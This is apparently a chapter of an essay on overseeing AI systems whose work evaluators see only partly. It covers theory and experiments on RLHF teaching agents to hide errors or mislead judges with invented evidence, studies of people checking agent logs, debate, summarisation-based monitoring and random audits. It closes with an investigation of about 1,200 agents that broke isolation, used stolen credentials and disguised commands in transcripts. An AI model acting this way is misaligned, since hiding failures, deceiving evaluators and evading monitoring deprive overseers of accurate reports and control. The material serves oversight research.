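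The evaluator reads only the log. If the driver is in the log but CUDA isn't, the agent either stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely rates the log at −2. If the agent reports the failure openly, the total is −4, so hiding it raises the rating by 2 points but lowers the actual total by 1.

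Here are the average returns for two versions of the example. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Real return (50% chance of success) | Believed return (50% suspicion) | Real return (10% chance of success) | Believed return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
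| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the version with a 50% chance of success, normal logging is best, but training leads the AI to hide errors because that looks best to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. More suspicion would remove the incentive to hide errors only if the evaluator were more than five sixths (about 83%) sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. At 80%, the evaluator still rates a quiet log at −3.8, just above the −4 for an open failure.

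In the version where installing CUDA has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But stopping leaves a quiet log, and the evaluator strongly suspects that quiet logs hide errors. Training therefore favors an agent that tries to install CUDA with full logging, which shows that nothing is hidden but will probably fail. This is overjustification, and it lowers the return from 1 to −2.5. No level of suspicion would have led to the right policy. An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides errors produces either a visible success or the same quiet log as an agent that stopped, so it looks better than stopping however suspicious the evaluator is.

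Another of their examples shows that trust can cause the same trouble. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal NumPy installation writes nothing to the log when it succeeds. The agent can choose a detailed log instead, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the clutter, the best policy is the normal installation, but training never leads to it. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a quiet log means success, the trained agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it. Below 30%, the trained agent uses the detailed log.

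Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator. The agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These runs confirm the calculations but don't show how real evaluators read logs.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. Suppose we correct this by telling the learning algorithm exactly what the evaluator believes on reading each log. The algorithm can then look for a return function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the choices that the evaluator made. Often there are many. If we add to $V$ any function $V'$ that satisfies

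$$\sum_w B(w \mid s)\,V'(w) = 0 \quad \text{for every summary } s$$

then every verdict stays the same, and so does every choice. The only restriction is that $V'$ must itself be a possible return function, built from rewards for the states that the system passes through. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity, and prove that unlimited comparisons determine the evaluator's objective up to this set and a constant.

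In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors. Both histories have a true value of 11. An evaluator who thinks them equally likely rates the log at their average value, which is 11. That average would be the same if success with hidden errors were worth 111 and success with normal logging were worth −89. More comparisons would measure the average more precisely but would not determine the two values, and a system that learned 111 and −89 would always hide errors.

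The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. A state has the same reward wherever it occurs, so the algorithm can work out the value of stopping after Python from logs with only one explanation. It can then use that value and the evaluator's rating of the quiet log to work out the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four settings where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain there. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the agent still hid its errors. They also constructed a case where some of the objectives that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs is therefore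 not automatically safer unless the system can act cautiously when several objectives fit the feedback.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. Let $\lambda_i(w)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a history, $\epsilon_i(s)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present on seeing the summary, and $r_i$ how much they value it. Then

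$$V(w) = \sum_i \lambda_i(w)\,r_i \qquad\qquad J(s) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(s)\,r_i$$

The same values $r_i$ appear in both equations. If developers know what the evaluator believed, they can work out the values from the verdicts and then apply them to what really happened.

For a robot hand like the one from 2017, the two features might be "grasped" and "crushed". In one clip, the evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball without damage, and gives it a 10. In another, they see the hand grasp the ball and crush it, and give it a −20. Grasping is therefore worth 10 and crushing −30. The developers can use these values to correct verdicts on clips that fool the evaluator. A hand that only covers the ball has neither feature, so it's worth 0, although the evaluator would give it a 10. A grasp that crushes the far side of the ball, where the camera can't see, is worth −20, but the evaluator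 would give that a 10 as well.

This works only because the evaluator recognised crushing in at least one clip. Without that clip, the value of crushing could be any number. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the objective if the true features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes they see in some of the summaries. This condition is also necessary if developers know nothing about the values in advance. It doesn't require the evaluator to spot a harm every time it occurs, but it rules out learning about a harm that they never believe they have seen.

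The method needs much more information than ordinary RLHF. Developers must know which features the evaluator uses, what the evaluator believes on seeing each summary, and which features are really present. A good human simulator would supply the beliefs, but finding out which features are really present takes something like a direct translator, so the method depends on progress with the translation problem. A trivial version with "goodness" as its only feature always fits, but anyone who could measure how much goodness is really present would already know the objective. Lang and Forré therefore expect the method to be useful only where the evaluator's beliefs are easier to model than their values.

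A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can lead developers to infer badly wrong values. If an evaluator notices that the hand is only covering the ball and gives the clip a 0, but the developers assume the evaluator thought the hand was grasping it, they will conclude that grasping is worth nothing. However, Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred objective.

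The limit can still be too optimistic when the feedback barely separates two features. Suppose even the clearest available clip makes the evaluator only 10% sure that the ball was crushed, so they give it a 7 instead of a 10. Developers who mistakenly assume the evaluator was 20% sure will infer that crushing is worth −15 instead of −30, which halves the estimated harm.

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a person's beliefs exactly, and propose a looser requirement called covering. A model covers the evaluator's true belief model if it can represent every objective, and every pattern of feedback, that is compatible with the true one. It does this if a linear formula turns the model's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. A covering model that also leaves no ambiguity can replace the true one. They suggest building such models from large pre-trained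 networks, whose internal features may be rich enough to include the human ones, but they haven't tested this in experiments. With richer features, however, the feedback has to determine more values.

### Misleading answers from trained language models

The theory says what training on verdicts rewards, but a real system may or may not learn it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people as the final judges, on two tasks where they could check the truth independently:

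- In the reading task, a model saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The 10 evaluators, all students with experience in Python, had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

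Wen and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For reading, they tried two stand-ins, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

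The evaluators then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, some given before training and some after, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training hardly changed how often the models were right.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
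| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes for reading in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

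In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator wrote that made-up statistics showed the wrong answer was correct. In the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out and usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

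### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for the human evaluator during training, was given none of the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could teach little except persuasive argument. When Chandna et al. reran the original training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

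They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found almost no improvement. When they kept the new model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though, as it had in their rerun of the original experiment. The result therefore seems to depend on other details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

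Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They point out that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because real evaluators don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

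The second point is partly right, since Lang and colleagues' theory describes an evaluator who can't check the source. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model being trained. A model with the full text can win approval by being right, and the 72% suggests that training will often teach it to do so. The reading experiment is reasonable evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the evaluator can tell what is true, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The original paper didn't mention the missing text and presented the effect as a result of standard practice.

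Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so their results don't address the rise in approved wrong answers. Those models did fool those evaluators more often. The programming result has also held up better. In that experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they have not fixed them and rerun the experiment.

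Other experiments suggest the same thing but use simulated evaluators. Lang and Forré cite one by Denison and colleagues in which a language model altered a file that the evaluator couldn't see, so that a checklist appeared complete. Wen and colleagues had distinguished that experiment from their own because its designers built the reward to be exploitable. After the critique, that difference looks smaller.

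Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, where the feedback came from ordinary users rather than paid annotators. A developer can give annotators the full passage and more time, but has much less control over how carefully users check an answer before approving it.

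## Checking a summary against what it describes

An evaluator who can open the full record can check the summary against it. Software for AI agents often allows this by showing a log of the agent's actions alongside its final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

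### What people miss in an agent's log

The agent carried out tasks in a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI. The interface listed the agent's plan, each action it took and a short summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could take over at any point. Many attempts still ended with a wrong result:

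- 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every appetiser with tuna on a recipe website
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

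The person and the agent produced these results together, so we can't calculate from them how often someone who reads a log overlooks an error. The second study tested only the checking: participants received finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full log, but first saw one of three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation display was a paragraph of explanation with links to screenshots. The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

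| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But participants' explanations suggest that the display also mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread a price on one of them.

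For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the evidence in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

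| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they approved a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they approved a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Each percentage in the first row comes from 48 verdicts, so the improvement is two verdicts. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Both extra correct verdicts were on right answers, which participants sometimes rejected with the old display but never with the new one.

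With the old display, people were much less sure of their mistaken approvals than of their sound ones, so an organisation could have sent every low-confidence approval to a second reader. With the new display, people were slightly more confident in their mistaken approvals, so that rule would have sent the second reader the wrong cases. The study is small, and the increase in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

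The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had logged it as met, even if this was false. The checklist was therefore a second summary of the agent's account, and it could help people find their way around the log but couldn't reveal a false entry in it. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may be why accuracy hardly differed between the displays.

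### Checking that raises confidence

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators more time and access to outside sources. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also got a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

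The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Neither group did better than someone would have done by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking. Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but their results give no sign that starting from the AI's answer made the research more accurate.

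After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

In individual cases, greater confidence in a wrong answer can be reasonable. Suppose each argument makes six factual claims. If the answer is right, all six are true, and if it is wrong, exactly one is false. Someone who checks three claims at random and finds nothing wrong should raise their confidence from 75% to about 86%, even if they have missed a false claim. But for half of the wrong answers they would find the false claim and their confidence would drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers would fall to about 43%. The participants' average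 confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have overlooked evidence against the answer or given too much weight to evidence for it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

In their other study, 192 people each talked with GPT-3.5 about four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's first answer. Half of them began by reading an argument for each of the two possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but when the model's first answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than people who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

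In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally picked the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in several different ways. Looking for contradictions won't work on a system that defends a false answer consistently, and the models in Wen and colleagues' reading task became more consistent in defending false answers during training.

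In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that participants did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

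### Two advisers instead of one

Reading an argument for each answer is a simple form of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. Debate directly counters selective disclosure. If one debater reports that the median well holds 4 units, the other can point to the well with 1,004, and the judge has to check one reading instead of a thousand.

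Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge could not read the story. They saw only the arguments and some short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Their score was

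$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. The first term rewards judges for stating their real beliefs. The second makes them stop when another round seems unlikely to help, since in an endless debate the debaters could end up quoting the whole story.

For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, called a consultant, who had as much space as two debaters combined. A coin toss decided whether the consultant defended the right or wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a consultant, although the debates were about a third shorter.

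In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. A more skilled consultant would presumably hide evidence better, while a more skilled honest debater would miss less of it, so the advantage of debate might grow as AI systems improve. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Better training for judges could fix this.

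When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their instructions didn't bring out its abilities. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later tested language models as debaters and did find an advantage for debate. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. By far the most common problem in consultancies was again that judges couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

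These comparisons make debate look more useful than it would be in practice, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems choose which answer to defend, and often choose correctly. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 95% of the time, which is better than the 84% in the debates about stories. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than by consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer. In an experiment they describe by Kenton and colleagues, which used weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it did help when the AI under examination was wrong.

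Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose debate leads people to reject 60% of that system's wrong answers, but also 4% of its right ones. Their accuracy would be 94.2%, slightly below the 95% they would get by always agreeing with the system. But they would accept a wrong answer in 2% of cases instead of 5%. If wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong refusals, debate is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

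People may also be better judges of debates than the AI models often used in their place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, and found that debate helped the human judges correct their judgments but did not help the weaker models do so. The human judges were not experts, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain their success. If the finding holds up, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

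But debate may become less reliable as the systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, but the success rates of all four fell as the system became stronger.

Most people who use AI have only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this situation as a series of checks, and separates two ways a check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it wrongly. If the first happens at most 20% of the time and the second at most 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. However, the checks aren't independent if the person has confirmation bias,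 because they become less critical of a claim once it has passed the first check.

### Summaries of summaries

Debate works best when there is a specific question with competing answers. An evaluator who doesn't yet know what to ask needs an overview of the whole record, and a common way to produce one is to summarise in stages. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 on novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. An algorithm cut each book into passages, and the model summarised every passage. It then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Each stage made the text five to ten times shorter. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same stage, to give it some context from earlier in the book.

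During training, people compared each summary only with the text the model had been given at that stage, so they didn't have to read the book. Having people read whole books would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

The intermediate summaries also let an evaluator trace a claim back to its source. Suppose a record has 1,000 passages, and each summary combines ten texts from the level below. An evaluator who doubts a sentence at the top can read the ten summaries beneath it, find the one the sentence came from, and do the same twice more to reach the original passage. They read at most 30 short texts instead of 1,000 passages. But this only works for claims that appear in the summary, so if the model left out the contaminated well at the lowest level, the evaluator has no sentence to trace.

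Checking each stage separately can also miss errors that depend on context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person comparing the summary with the passage alone might well approve it. The mistake then becomes part of the input to the next stage, where it looks like any other fact.

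Losses build up in the same way. If each of five levels keeps a relevant detail with probability 0.95, the detail reaches the top with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

For a detail to survive five levels 95% of the time, each level would have to keep it about 99% of the time. This assumes that the levels are independent, which is only roughly true. A murder will probably survive every level, while a detail that looks trivial may have little chance at any of them. Wu and colleagues found that people rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than those from any single stage, which they attribute to accumulating errors. Their best model's summaries were also much worse than human ones on average, although GPT-3 is very old and current models should do much better.

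Information can disappear even if every stage works as intended. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing resentment spread across a novel. Each sign may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, even though resentment is a major theme of the book. A better summariser at the top can't recover the theme, because the chapter summaries it works from have left out the signs.

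*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic began using the same approach to look for misuse of Claude after releasing a version that can operate a computer. The system has only two levels: it summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on what the user is doing. The report includes a rating of possible harm and references to typical interactions, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence.

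This method can reveal harms that no single interaction would show. A request to click a button on a website may be part of software testing or come from a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers with huge numbers of fake clicks. Only the pattern across many requests distinguishes the two. Besides a list of harms to look for, the model had instructions to flag anything else that was clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

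Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the lower-level summaries with the original interactions. They found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether an interaction was harmful. At those rates, a user with 300 interactions like those sampled would have about 12 summaries that weren't accurate enough and about six that weren't complete enough. Sumers and colleagues give no such percentages for the reports on users, which are harder to check, but describe them as highly reliable. Reviewers who thought a report pointed to misuse read the interactions it cited, along with a random selection of others. This is a good test of whether an accusation is fair, but it reveals little about missed misuse, because a report that wrongly made a user look harmless would not have led to this review.

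### Random audits

To find problems that the summary doesn't mention, an evaluator can pick parts of the record at random and read them in full. If 1% of segments contain a serious problem, and the evaluator recognises it whenever they see it, then 100 independent checks find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 300 checks, the probability rises to 0.95. The length of the record makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. The evaluator has to choose the segments after the summariser has finished, because if the choice were available earlier, the summariser could describe only those segments carefully.

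An audit that finds no bad segments can show that they are probably rare, but not that there are none. If 3% of segments were bad, 100 checks would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so an evaluator who finds none in 100 checks can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% are bad.

Human error weakens these figures. In the test of the redesigned Magentic-UI display, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. If auditors recognised serious problems at the same rate, their probability of finding at least one in 100 checks would be 0.42 instead of 0.63.

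Random audits are of little use for finding a single rare event. If one segment in 100,000 records the theft of a password, checking 100 segments at random has a 0.1% chance of including it. If one of the water supply's 1,000 wells is bad, an official who tests 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to test 950 for a 95% chance. Searching for a specific danger, such as a reading above the limit, is far more efficient than sampling, but the official must know what to search for.

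Auditing single segments also cannot reveal a problem that exists only across segments. An auditor could read every request in a click farm's history, one at a time, without finding a bad one. Sampling larger units, such as a user's whole history, helps if one unit contains all of the harm. But if the click farm spreads its requests over 50 accounts, each account's history may look innocent too. The auditor would then need to compare accounts, and even 1,000 accounts make almost 500,000 pairs.

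### Reading the record of 1,200 agents

An investigation from August 2026 faced all of these difficulties. The previous month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research tried to determine what the agents had done. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and six days at OpenAI's offices.

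Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so the investigators couldn't have read even one transcript in full. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often divided the work among further agents. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a few excerpts for the investigators to read. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too long to check thoroughly.

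To find out how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts had small gaps. A large gap in the data would probably show up in a sample of 100 messages, but a few missing agents could still have done something important. The check also didn't test whether the analysis agents had described events correctly.

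On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way is a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out such limits, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts.

The investigators caught some of the analysis agents' errors only after a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the analysis by hand, but an excerpt often made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to rely on the agents' judgement much of the time.

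A subtler problem was the wording of the analysis, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to another company's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, but it used the same model and was a weak check. It suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

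About 5% of the agents under investigation were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't notice the analysis agents lying but couldn't rule it out. The investigators thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In roughly 7% of them, agents had disguised some of their commands, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. A summary could match such a transcript exactly and still be wrong about what the agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, and they saw no sign of anything more ambitious.
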